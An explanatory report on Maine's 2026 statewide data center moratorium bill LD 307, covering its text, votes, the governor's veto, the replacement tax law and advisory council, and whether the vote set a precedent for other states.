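# Maine's 2026 data center moratorium vote as a precedent for other states and the industry

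## Data center moratoriums and the meanings of precedent

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers, usually while officials write rules for them. Many American towns and counties have adopted one since 2025. In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later. Commentators still treated the vote as a precedent. Whether it was one depends partly on what "precedent" can mean between states that have no power over each other, and partly on data centers themselves, which have changed a great deal in a few years.

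### What a data center is, and why laws measure it in megawatts

A data center is a building full of networked computers that store data and run software, including AI models. Companies have used data centers for decades to store photographs, stream films and process online purchases. The buildings also contain cooling systems, power distribution equipment and backup generators, which are usually diesel (Wiseman 2026, Penn State Center for Energy Law and Policy). The computers use roughly half of the electricity and cooling typically uses another 40%, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026).

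AI has increased the scale of data centers' power demand. Training a model takes large numbers of specialized chips running together, and the servers typically work about 80% of the time. Answering users' queries afterwards takes more servers as usage grows. These chips also draw far more power in the same space. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. A data center's floor area is therefore a poor guide to how much power it will draw from the grid.

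The industry calls its largest sites "hyperscale". Lawson and colleagues give the usual minimum as 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, and researchers at the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) add a power rating above 100 megawatts. Lawmakers tend to write a megawatt threshold into the bill instead of using the term. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers*, a briefing for the National Conference of State Legislatures, finds that states' thresholds for a "large load" on the grid range from 20 to 100 megawatts.

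A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. That rate matters because utilities build for the worst few hours of the year, generally the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. For most other hours, Lawson and colleagues note, the American grid has capacity to spare. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that drew 20 MW without a break for a year would use:

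20 MW × 24 hours × 365 days = 175,200 megawatt-hours

By Wiseman's rule of thumb, one megawatt of continuous supply serves 400 to 600 homes, so 20 MW would serve 8,000 to 12,000. Another IEA page equates 100 MW with 100,000 households, which would put 20 MW at 20,000. The two estimates assume different amounts of electricity per home and give only a sense of scale. The same IEA page puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 MW. A 20 MW threshold falls within that range and would cover some sites that have nothing to do with AI.

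The big AI campuses are far above 20 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest one operating in November 2026 at about 1,037 MW. Amazon runs it for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle. Microsoft plans one of about 2,263 MW in Wisconsin. A 1,000 MW campus draws fifty times as much power as a 20 MW data center, and at full draw all year it would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. All American data centers together used about 192 million megawatt-hours in 2024, by the federal estimate that Lawson and colleagues cite, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Annual figures calculated from capacity are ceilings, since a site does not always run at capacity, but Epoch AI's capacity figures count only the computing hardware and exclude cooling.

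### The concerns behind the bills

Most objections to data centers start from how much electricity they use. When a utility builds lines and power plants for a new customer, regulators may let it recover the cost from all its customers. But a large new customer can also push rates down, because its purchases spread the utility's fixed costs over more sales.

The evidence so far is more favorable to data centers than the debate suggests. Lawson and colleagues cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that the states with the most data center growth generally saw electricity prices fall between 2019 and 2025. But a team led by North Carolina State University projected that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise average national electricity costs by 6% to 29%. The two results are compatible because growth is cheap only until the grid runs out of spare capacity, which makes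 a state's past bills a poor guide to its future ones.

Reliability is the same problem at peak hours, when new demand could exceed what the grid can deliver. Water use depends on the cooling design. Wiseman explains that evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air conditioning but more water. Noise near the servers reaches about 90 decibels, though there is hardly any peer-reviewed research on what neighbors hear. Most of the jobs end with construction. McWard's figures are up to 1,500 workers during construction and about 10 to 20 permanent positions.

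### How a moratorium works

A moratorium specifies which officials must stop approving projects, what size of project it covers, and when it ends. Under LD 307, as set out in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, no municipality or state agency could accept an application or issue a permit for a data center of 20 MW or more before November 1, 2027. Such a measure restricts developers only indirectly, since a company can still buy land and draw up plans but can't get the permits it needs to build. Data centers already running can usually continue to operate. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* describes several local moratoria, including a 100-day pause adopted by DeKalb County, Georgia, in 2025 that expressly protected existing sites.

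A government that sets an end date for its moratorium and does the promised study is in a much better position if a developer sues. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026), a survey of such measures, defines a moratorium as a temporary halt that serves an active planning process and answers identified concerns; a halt that lacks any of these features becomes a ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and a landowner who cannot build may argue that a halt amounts to a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat 32 months of building halts around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, but it suggested that courts should be skeptical of any halt longer than a year.

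A ban has no end date, and a local government normally has to adopt one through the full procedure for changing its zoning. News reports often call temporary pauses "bans" too, which makes them sound more drastic than they are. A zoning rule changes the lasting conditions for building. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that state law gave it no power to impose a blanket pause, so it ended developers' automatic right to build and now requires special approval for each project. A tax change alters what a project costs without affecting permits. By McWard's count, 38 states offer data centers tax incentives, which a legislature can reduce or repeal. A rival version of LD 307, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, combined a pause with a halt on state financial incentives for sites of the same size.

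### What towns, legislatures and governors can each do

Towns and counties make most decisions about where data centers can be built, using power delegated by the state. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Under Dillon's Rule, it may act only where the state has given permission. Many states mix the two, giving cities more freedom than townships or counties.

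Maine towns may adopt moratoriums, but the Maine Legislature's *§4356. Moratoria* requires them to show that they need one, either to avoid overburdening public facilities or because existing rules cannot prevent serious harm. A moratorium may last 180 days, and the town may renew it for further 180-day periods if the problem persists and the town is making reasonable progress on it. Local officials elsewhere have found that they had less power than they thought. In Texas, where counties generally lack zoning authority, Hill County rescinded its moratorium two weeks after passing it, following a $100 million lawsuit, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

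A state legislature, unlike a town, can stop every municipality and state agency from issuing permits. It can also prevent towns from restricting data centers, as West Virginia did in 2025 when it barred local governments from limiting certain large projects. States also oversee what utilities charge, so a legislature worried about electricity bills can tell regulators to write a large-load tariff, which sets a separate price and contract for very large users, without restricting construction. The federal government regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets.

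A legislature's vote is neither necessary nor sufficient for a statewide data center pause. The governor can veto the bill, though lawmakers may then try to override the veto. Maine's governor has ten days to act after receiving a bill, as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted when LD 307 passed. A governor can also act without the legislature, but more narrowly, by directing executive agencies. In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain environmental permits by executive order instead of signing a broader bill.

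### Three senses of precedent

None of these powers crosses a state line, so a vote in Maine's legislature creates no duties for lawmakers in Ohio or Georgia. A federal appeals court's ruling on one state's law, by contrast, binds the other states in its circuit, and legislators notice. Researchers who ran plagiarism software on state laws found that a new law typically borrows about 3% of its text from an earlier one, but 21.1% when the state's own federal circuit has upheld the earlier law (London School of Economics blog, 2016). A vetoed bill never reaches a court, so it cannot receive that kind of endorsement.

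A vote can still be a precedent in a looser sense, as model text, as a signal or as a cause. Each is a different claim and needs different evidence.

**Model text** is wording or design that another legislature copies. American zoning law spread this way. A federal advisory committee printed a model act in the 1920s, and Bommarito notes that most states adopted some form of it within a decade. Researchers find copying by comparing the wording of bills and then checking their dates. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared the wording of about 500,000 state bills using an algorithm that biologists devised to match genetic sequences. The algorithm lines up two texts word by word, adds points for matches and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps, so a copied passage still scores well after a drafter changes a section number or the name of the state.

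Shared procedural phrasing is weak evidence that a bill copied Maine's, because bills on any subject use it. A 20 MW threshold is nearly as uninformative, because states were already using that figure to define large loads. A long definition repeated clause by clause would be better evidence, but both bills may have taken it from a third party. According to LSE (2015), Oklahoma's 2011 law on justifiable force repeats whole passages of a 2005 model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. Data center bills could also share a source, since the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, publishes sample language for moratorium legislation. A drafter's admission of copying would settle the question fastest. Without one, the test is whether a later bill repeats distinctive wording that appeared earlier in Maine's and does not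 come from a shared template.

**A signal** is an event that changes what politicians, investors or developers expect elsewhere. In Braun and Gilardi's (2006) theory, governments judge a policy by how well it would work and what they would gain from it, and choices made elsewhere can change either estimate. LD 307 never took effect, so other states could not learn from it whether a pause works, but both the vote and the veto could change their view of the politics.

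The stronger evidence that the vote served as a signal is a change in conduct afterward, such as a lender adding a condition, a developer dropping a site, or a committee chair scheduling a hearing on a stalled bill. Comment is weaker evidence, particularly from people with a stake. In WBUR's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026), Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, read the bill as proof that the state would shut out an industry it found politically unfavorable. He was arguing against the bill. He may also have accurately forecast how developers would react, but only their later decisions could show that.

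**A cause** is an event without which another state would not have acted, or not so soon. This is the most demanding sense and the one people usually have in mind when they talk of dominoes. Political scientists call the general pattern policy diffusion, which Boehmke and Witmer (2004), in *Disentangling Diffusion*, define as a state being likelier to adopt a policy because others already have. (Strictly, Maine adopted nothing, so the definition has to stretch to cover a vote.)

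Similar laws in several states do not establish that one state influenced another. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, modeled governments trying policies whose benefits they do not yet know. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience; in the other, governments also learn from one another. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Data center bills could easily have arisen independently too, since legislators in many states were hearing the same complaints about the same kind of building. By March 6, 2026, more than a month before Maine's final vote, lawmakers in at least 11 other states had introduced pause bills (States Newsroom, *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*,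 2026).

Showing that Maine's vote caused another state to act requires a credible case about what would have happened without it. Useful evidence would include legislators who changed their votes and cited Maine as the reason, or a stalled bill that moved right after Maine's vote while nothing else in that state had changed.

Electricity bills are rising in two invented states, Alder and Birch. In January a senator in Alder files a bill to pause data centers above 25 MW for a year, and a week later a representative in Birch files a nearly identical one. Both took the wording from the same advocacy group's website. Alder's legislature passes its bill in April, Birch's passes its own in June, and newspapers report that Birch has followed Alder's lead.

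On these facts, Alder's vote was not the source of Birch's bill. The shared wording came from the website, and the bill existed before Alder voted on anything. If the leaders in Birch had already counted a majority in March and set the June date, Alder's vote was not a cause either. It might still have been a signal if a developer with a site in Birch saw the April vote and put its plans on hold.

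Now suppose that the Birch bill was two votes short in March, and that in May two senators began supporting it, explaining that they had not wanted their state to go first. The texts and filing dates are the same as before, but this time Alder's vote helped the Birch bill pass. Filing dates can rule out that one state's vote prompted another state's bill, but not that it helped the bill pass.

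## Maine's bill, its veto and what the state did instead

Maine had no large data center operating when its legislators took up LD 307. The newspaper website Central Maine reported in April 2026 that the state had little data center construction compared with the rest of the country, though proposals had become more frequent over the previous year. Proposals in Wiscasset and Lewiston had already "fizzled out or been shot down". The state's first large site was still in development at the former Loring Air Force Base in Limestone, with no clear opening date.

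Much of the argument for acting early was about electricity prices. Stanton's *Susan Collins vs. Troy Jackson on AI Data Centers*, published during the 2026 campaign, quotes Senator Susan Collins as saying that Maine's are the fourth highest in the country. In the April debate on LD 307, Democratic state senator Mark Lawrence said that rising gas and oil prices were already pushing electricity prices up, and that Maine didn't need "an additional risk" while it still had time to study the question.

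Melanie Sachs, the Democrat who sponsored LD 307 and was House chair of the energy committee, also wanted a plan before many developers arrived. Governor Mills set up a state task force on AI in 2024, and in fall 2025 it recommended that Maine develop a "playbook" for data center proposals. Sachs told the House about projects in other states where the promised jobs had never appeared.

Opponents argued that the moratorium was unnecessary or would backfire. Steven Foster, a Republican representative, said that environmental and local rules already covered data centers and that Maine would never attract buildings as large as those going up elsewhere (Budion, 2026, *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*). Matt Harrington, a Republican senator, predicted that developers would build in coal-burning states instead and that Maine would get the pollution. His point about emissions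 is reasonable, but it doesn't address the concern about electricity bills, since Maine's customers would not pay for power lines built to serve a data center in Ohio. Nicole Grohoski, a Democratic senator, offered people who wanted data centers a reason to support state rules. Without them, she said, residents would keep stopping projects town by town, and "they're not going to happen anyhow".

### What the bill would have done

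LD 307 was a placeholder for its first year. The House received it in January 2025 as "An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities and Technology", a concept draft for a committee to fill in later. LegiScan's legislative record, *ME LD307*, shows that the legislature carried the bill over into 2026. On March 5 the energy committee split three ways, with two groups backing different versions of a pause and a third opposing the bill. Mills later pointed out that the moratorium was added only after the bill's public hearing.

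LD 307's filing date does not show that other states copied Maine's moratorium. The bill was filed more than a year before bills filed in early 2026, but the committee did not report out the moratorium text until March 20, two weeks after States Newsroom had counted pause bills in at least 11 other states.

Committee Amendment A, the version the Maine Legislature passed, applied to towns, state agencies and "quasi-independent" state entities, which are public bodies outside the ordinary departments. It would have barred them from even accepting an application for a data center of 20 MW or more, so developers could not have filed early to hold a place in line. The halt covered approvals for "development, construction or operation". Including "operation" would have stopped projects that had building permits but still needed other approvals before they could open.

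The bill defined a data center as a facility that primarily contains equipment to process, store and transmit digital information, with environmental controls to keep that equipment working. It did not distinguish between AI and other computing, or between a large technology company and a local firm. It also did not specify how to measure a site's "load". The committee's rival version, Committee Amendment B, added together all the demand on a single site or adjoining parcels under common ownership. Under Amendment A, a developer with two 15 MW buildings side by side might have argued that neither reached the threshold.

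The 20 MW threshold might also have restricted the project at Loring, although Sachs said she had written the pause so that the project could continue. The developer, LiquidCool Solutions, had a commitment from the utility Versant Power for 24 MW, on top of 2 MW already available in the building, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. The total of 26 MW was above the threshold, and Amendment A contained no exemption for the site. The project could have gone ahead below 20 MW, or on approvals it already held, but perhaps not at the size its developer had planned.

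Some accounts say the pause would have ended in October 2027, but that date comes from an earlier draft. The version Central Maine described in March would have lasted until 90 days after the next legislature's first session, a date Sachs expected to fall around October 2027. The committee replaced that formula with a fixed date. Under the text both chambers passed, the pause would have run until November 1, 2027, when the section would have been repealed automatically.

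Alongside the pause, the bill created a Maine Data Center Coordination Council. The state's energy commissioner would have chaired it, with 13 other members:

- six from state offices and public bodies, covering community affairs, economic development, environmental protection, utility regulation, broadband and the interests of utility customers
- three from electric utilities
- one each from the Maine Municipal Association, the Wabanaki Alliance (which represents tribal nations in Maine), an environmental group and a labor organization

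No seat went to a data center company. Amendment B would have added a member with expertise in designing and running the buildings.

Most of the council's work concerned electricity. It had to examine forecasts of demand in Maine and across New England and find ways to protect ratepayers. The bill listed several options, including charging impact fees, requiring data centers to supply their own energy, and cutting their consumption when the grid was under strain. The council also had to assess water use, emissions and effects on land, and decide what developers should disclose about their plans, which included examining nondisclosure agreements. Towns would have received guidance on evaluating proposals and on community benefit agreements, which are binding contracts in which a developer promises a locality specific jobs, payments or limits.

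The council was also to review data center legislation that other states had considered or adopted, so the legislators who voted for the first statewide pause were planning to borrow from other states. After at least five meetings and public comment, the council was to report by February 1, 2027. That would have left nine months to turn its advice into law before the pause ended.

### When the bill passed, and who voted for it

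News reports give different dates for LD 307's passage because the House voted to enact it twice. Budion reported "final approval" on April 9, the day after the first House vote, but also noted that the bill still needed funding. The Senate had put it on the special appropriations table, which holds bills that cost money until lawmakers decide whether to fund them.

The sum in question was $95,000 for the council's outside help. On April 13 the House adopted an amendment from Representative Gattine that took the cost out of the state's General Fund, as the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* shows, and made the Public Utilities Commission pay instead. Since the text had changed, the House had to enact it again. It did so on April 14, and the Senate followed that evening. April 14 is therefore the date on which Maine's legislature passed the bill.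 LegiScan's record gives the main votes:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept Committee Amendment A | 80 | 62 |
| April 6 | House | Add exemptions | 29 | 115 |
| April 6 | House | Approve the text | 82 | 62 |
| April 8 | Senate | Accept Committee Amendment A | 21 | 14 |
| April 8 | House | Enact, before the funding change | 83 | 66 |
| April 14 | House | Enact the final text | 79 | 62 |
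| April 14 | Senate | Enact the final text | 21 | 13 |
| April 29 | House | Override the veto | 72 | 65 |

Maine's official roll calls list legislators by name but not by party. Democratic support was nearly unanimous, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Sachs called the support "strong, bipartisan" in a statement the Maine House Democrats released on the day of passage. Both descriptions could be accurate if nearly all Democrats and a few Republicans voted for the bill, but the Republicans Budion quoted from the debate all opposed it. One of them, Senator Jeff Timberlake, was excused from the final vote, according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026). His absence probably explains why the number of no votes in the Senate fell from 14 to 13 in six days.

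The bill passed comfortably, with 56% in favor in the final House vote and 62% in the Senate, but both votes were well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

### The dispute over Jay

By April the debate had narrowed to a few actual projects, mainly one in Jay, a town in Franklin County. The Androscoggin Mill, a paper mill there, had a boiler explosion in 2020 and closed in 2023. It made up about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. After other plans for the site failed, the town spent two years working on a $550 million data center.

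The developer, Tony McDonald, planned an 82 MW site. He told Central Maine that he understood the worry about the vast sites that power AI, but that his project was "getting caught up in this big dragnet". The site would be small beside the largest AI campuses, which draw more than ten times as much power, but 82 MW is still four times the bill's threshold and well above the IEA's range for a traditional data center. By Wiseman's rule of thumb, that much power would supply roughly 33,000 to 49,000 homes.

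The project had the permits it needed to start building, but not what McDonald called "the permits to end." He expected to need more permits once construction was finished, and LD 307 would have stopped agencies from issuing them. A lender or tenant would have had good reason to hesitate over a finished building that might not be allowed to open. The developers in Jay and Sanford, where another company had proposed a data center, both said the pause would effectively kill their projects.

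Legislators had two ways to allow the Jay project but used neither. Committee Amendment B would have let developers petition the Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. Applicants would have needed to control the site already and hold either a binding grid connection agreement or the utility's written confirmation that capacity was available without upgrades at ratepayers' expense. They would also have had to show that they could finance the project and would pay for any new infrastructure. The commission would then have had to find that the data center would not materially raise grid costs or harm local water resources. An exempted site could have expanded only with the commission's permission and drawn no more than 100 MW through the utility's lines.

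The Jay project might have passed these tests, since it was under contract and planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. But reviewing petitions would have cost the commission $201,608 in consulting, more than twice the cost of the council. The House chose Amendment A on March 26.

Another attempt came on April 6, when Sachs herself moved a House amendment. Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, described it as a path forward for select projects, and Central Maine described it as an exemption for Jay. The amendment failed 29 to 115. Only 62 members voted against the bill itself that day, so even if all of them also opposed the amendment, around 50 of the amendment's opponents must have supported the moratorium. Members who wanted no moratorium had a tactical reason to vote against the amendment, because an exemption would have removed the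 governor's objection.

Legislators knew about that objection before the final vote on April 14. Mills had repeated in Bangor on April 10 that Jay needed the jobs, "with appropriate guardrails". The legislature still sent her the bill without the exemption, and it lacked the votes to override a veto.

There was a principled case for refusing to exempt Jay. The town would get the tax revenue, but customers across the state could pay if the data center required new power lines or pushed up the price of electricity. Neither a town's consent nor a developer's promise can settle whether that will happen. Amendment B addressed this by requiring the developer to prove its case to the utility regulator. An exemption for Jay alone would have rested on the legislature's own judgment of a single project.

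### The veto and the failed override

Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24. In her letter to legislators, published by the Maine Governor's Office, she called a moratorium "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She objected to the missing exemption and wrote that she "would have signed this bill if it had included it".

Most of the letter is about Jay. Mills, a long-time resident of Franklin County, cited more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and substantial property tax revenue. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all written to her in support. The figure for permanent jobs deserves some caution, because it is at least five times the 10 to 20 that McWard gives for data centers generally, and the project was still only a plan.

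Mills's reasoning is also somewhat inconsistent. She reassured legislators that the Jay project "as well as any other proposed data center in Maine" would have to meet strict state standards on natural resources, water and noise. Maine hardly needed a moratorium if those standards were good enough, and the Jay project needed scrutiny too if they were not. The best reading of the letter is that she accepted the case for a pause in general but thought the Jay site's history, existing equipment and local backing outweighed it.

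In the Maine House Democrats' *Sachs issues statement on governor’s decision to veto bill*, released the same day, Sachs said that the veto might protect one project but had "significant potential consequences for all ratepayers". She also accused Mills of rejecting the advice of the governor's own AI task force. That is only partly fair, because by Sachs's account the task force had asked for a playbook, and Mills promised in the veto letter to set up a body to do that work.

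Sachs also charged that Mills was "resisting the will of a majority of Maine people". Later polling gives this some support. A New York Times and Siena University poll of 619 Maine voters in September, which Stanton cites, found that 66% opposed building data centers in the United States and 29% favored it. But the question was about construction in general, and a voter who opposes that could still want a data center on an abandoned mill site in Jay.

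Reactions in Maine depended on local interests as much as on party. Central Maine reported that Tom Saviello, a Franklin County commissioner and the mill's former environmental manager, said the veto "took great courage", while environmental groups condemned it. McDonald said demolition could now begin in July. Labor unions and developers praised the governor, and some prominent Democrats said they would have signed the bill, according to Central Maine's *How Janet Mills’ data center veto reverberated around the country* (2026).

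The House took up the veto on April 29. An override needed 92 votes, two-thirds of the 137 members voting, and got 72, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Even if the 13 absent members had all voted to override, the total would have been 85 out of 150, 15 short of two-thirds. The bill had started in the House, so the failed vote there ended it. LegiScan lists April 29 as the date of the veto, which probably explains why some summaries give the wrong day for the veto.

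The next day Mills suspended her campaign for the US Senate. She was already far behind Graham Platner, her rival for the Democratic nomination, when the House voted, so the suspension is weak evidence that the veto hurt her.

### A tax law and a council, but no pause

On the day of the veto, Mills signed another data center bill, LD 713, sponsored by Kristen Cloutier, a Democrat from Lewiston. The law bars new data centers from two programs that reduce business taxes, the business equipment tax exemption and the Dirigo business incentive program. It applies to data centers that begin operating on or after August 1, 2026, according to *Maine LD 713*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The law covers only sites whose main purpose is to serve as a data center, so a company that keeps some servers to support another business is not affected.

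LD 713 raises the cost of building data centers in Maine by denying them some tax breaks, but it doesn't limit what developers can build. A form of Committee Amendment B's halt on incentives became law this way, even though the amendment failed. LD 307 had an end date, but none has been reported for LD 713. The law almost certainly covers the Jay project too, because a project that planned to start demolition in July could not have been operating by August. On the same day that Mills saved the project from the moratorium, she cut it off from tax breaks it might have used. The law also ordered a study of other incentives open to data centers, due on November 4.

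Five days later, as the House sustained her veto, Mills signed an executive order creating the Maine Data Center Advisory Council. Its goals are almost word for word the same as those of the council proposed in LD 307. *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*, from the Maine Governor's Office, describes a 15-person body, but the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council* lists 17 members. Thirteen of them fill seats that LD 307 would also have created. The other four come from the governor's policy office, the University of Maine, the Jackson Laboratory (a research institute) and a construction contractor. Unlike the council in the bill, this one has no seat for the Office of Community Affairs.

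The order also directed the energy department to start working with the Public Utilities Commission on protecting ratepayers, without waiting for the council to finish. The stated aim was for data centers to pay the full costs they create. One concern was stranded assets, which are lines and substations that a utility builds for a large customer and that other customers must keep paying for if that customer leaves. Another was that Maine might build too much new generating capacity for data centers that never arrived. On May 20 the department asked the commission to gather information on how Maine handles large data centers, and the commission opened a case.

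Maine got most of the study that LD 307 had called for, three days before the bill's deadline, as well as a tax law. It did not get the pause, so agencies could keep accepting applications and issuing permits during the months of study. Many towns, including Sanford, partly made up for this with their own moratoriums.

### The December recommendations and the next attempt

The council began meeting in June. The vast majority of speakers during public comment raised concerns, though some worried that Maine would miss out on the benefits of data centers (Budion, 2026, *Mainers tell advisory council they’re concerned about data centers*). In early December, the council released draft recommendations on environmental, energy and economic issues. They call for thorough protections against data centers (Budion, December 4, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*)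 and would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

None of this is in force. The draft was open to public comment in December, and the final report is due by January 29, 2027. The report can propose legislation, but only the legislature can pass it. Still, the draft's direction is notable because Mills created the council after vetoing a moratorium, and its members include utilities and a building contractor. On incentives, the draft extends the approach Maine had already taken in LD 713.

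Grohoski has resubmitted the moratorium from LD 307 with the same end date, November 1, 2027 (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*, Maine Senate Democrats). The new bill leaves out the council because one now exists. Sophie Warren, who moved from the House to the Senate after the November election, has submitted a separate bill to carry out the council's main recommendations.

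Grohoski expects the new bill to do better "with a new Governor and a new Legislature". The new governor is Hannah Pingree. Troy Jackson, the moratorium's best-known supporter in the 2026 campaigns, also ran for governor but was eliminated in the third round of the ranked-choice count in June's Democratic primary, which Pingree won (Maine Secretary of State, 2026). Stanton (2026) reported in *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran* that Jackson later replaced Platner as the party's candidate for the US Senate and beat Collins in November. As a US senator, he cannot vote on the state bill or sign it.

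While running for governor, Jackson supported a state moratorium. He criticized Mills's veto and said "We needed a pause on this", citing electricity, water, health and the use of personal data. By the Senate debate on October 13 he sounded more resigned. He said he was "not really supportive of data centers" but that Maine might have to deal with them, and he wanted either the federal government or the state to impose guardrails. His victory is weak evidence of what voters thought of a moratorium, because Collins also wanted guardrails, and in the September poll 41% of voters trusted Jackson more on data centers and 39% trusted Collins more, a gap well within the margin of error.

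Even with a sympathetic governor, Grohoski's bill will be hard to pass. She has written it as an emergency measure, which would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. That means 101 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate if every seat is counted, and LD 307 never got more than 83 and 21. An ordinary bill would need only a simple majority, but it wouldn't take effect until 90 days after the session ends. Sachs estimates that would be around October 2027, so the pause would last about a month before expiring on November 1.

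## How the press and analysts read Maine's vote in April 2026

Most commentary on LD 307 appeared between the legislature's final votes on April 14 and Mills's veto on April 24, before she had said whether she would sign the bill. Journalists asked whether other states would follow Maine, while trade groups and law firms focused more on how the vote would affect developers. Almost all thought the vote mattered beyond Maine, but few distinguished the claim that Maine would influence other states from the claim that those states were already heading the same way.

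### Articles that treated the bill as law

Some writers described the moratorium as if it were already in force. On April 15, the trade publication Capacity gave the ban's end date in *Maine becomes first US state to block new data centre construction* (2026), told operators planning smaller sites that they were unaffected "for now", and mentioned the governor only in the last line. Sophie Hurwitz did not mention the governor in Mother Jones' *Maine Said No to New Data Centers* (2026), published on April 17, and wrote that the legislature's moratorium was "freezing construction approvals". *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026), from the legal news service JURIST, called Maine the first state to "impede facility expansion" but added that the governor still had to act.

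The wire services were more careful. The Associated Press story that WBUR carried said Maine "could impose" the first statewide moratorium, and Reuters used similar wording in Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026). Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026), republished from The Daily Yonder, used "if enacted". The campaign group Food & Water Watch strongly supported the moratorium, but it also wrote "would enact" in *Maine Poised to Enact First State AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), because it was pressing Mills to sign.

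These differences matter when measuring the vote's effects. A lender who read in mid-April that Maine had blocked large data centers might have pulled out of a project there. The withdrawal would be evidence of how investors react to a ban, but only weak evidence of how they react to a vote.

### The expectation that other states would follow

The rest of the Mother Jones headline was "Other States Are Racing to Follow". Taken literally, "follow" means that Maine acted first and influenced the other states. Hurwitz's evidence was that twelve more states were considering moratoriums. But States Newsroom had already counted at least 11 in early March. In mid-April the Associated Press counted at least a dozen, and the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center counted 13. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026), published in May, counted 14 states with such bills in 2026,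 apparently including Maine.

The counts therefore hardly moved in the weeks around the vote, and they show no sign of a rush to follow Maine. They are a crude measure, since their compilers may have used different definitions and some legislatures, including Georgia's, had already adjourned. A state might also have responded to Maine by pushing an existing bill harder, which would not appear in a count of new bills.

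Hurwitz also quoted Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks government subsidies to corporations. LeRoy called the bill a "seismic shift in public opinion" and said that nobody had been entertaining a moratorium a year earlier, whereas "now a fourth of the states are". His fraction matches the number of states with moratorium bills (Maine and twelve others, or 26%), but a single legislator can introduce a bill, and none outside Maine had passed even one chamber.

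LeRoy's remark implies that the vote resulted from an earlier shift in public opinion. A national Quinnipiac University poll in March, which Governing cited, partly supports this. It found that 65% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities and 24% supported it. The poll shows that opposition was widespread before Maine's legislature voted, though a single poll can't show that opinion had shifted.

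The most specific forecast came from LeRoy's colleague Anthony Elmo, in Inside Climate News' *Maine Presses Pause on Large Data Centers* on April 15. Asked which state was most likely to follow Maine, Elmo said there was no clear answer but he was watching Illinois and Minnesota. Both had a backlash against data centers and elected officials who sympathized with it. He expected restrictions mainly in states where Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, partly because Republicans tend to be skeptical of regulation. He also warned against treating the issue as partisan, since he had seen people in both parties oppose particular projects.

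Elmo's reasons concern conditions inside Illinois and Minnesota, and would apply even if Maine had never voted. A moratorium in either state would show that he had read its politics correctly, but not that Maine had influenced it. Illinois would be more informative because it had no moratorium bill pending in mid-April, so any later bill could have borrowed from Maine's. His point about party control also needs qualifying after the veto, since Maine's bill failed even though Democrats held both chambers and the governorship.

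Grist's April article naming Illinois and Minnesota is the Inside Climate News story, republished through a collaboration called Climate Desk, so it does not add a second opinion. LeRoy and Elmo are also not fully independent of each other, because they work for the same organization, and LeRoy had told Mother Jones that data centers were "a bad deal". Much of the early press case for Maine's importance therefore came from one small group of critics who were not neutral, though they may have been right.

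Anirban Basu, chief economist of the Associated Builders and Contractors, a construction trade association, made a similar prediction despite having the opposite interest. He called Maine "the canary in the coal mine" and expected it to be the first of many states with a moratorium. Baxtel's *Maine set to become first state to freeze large data center construction* reported the remark on April 4, before the final votes. *The Maine Event* (2026), an April 17 summary by the research firm TechInsights, changed the phrase to "the canary in the server room". A canary warns miners about gas that is already there, so the comparison suits a forecast that many states share Maine's conditions, but it doesn't imply that Maine would change what any of them did.

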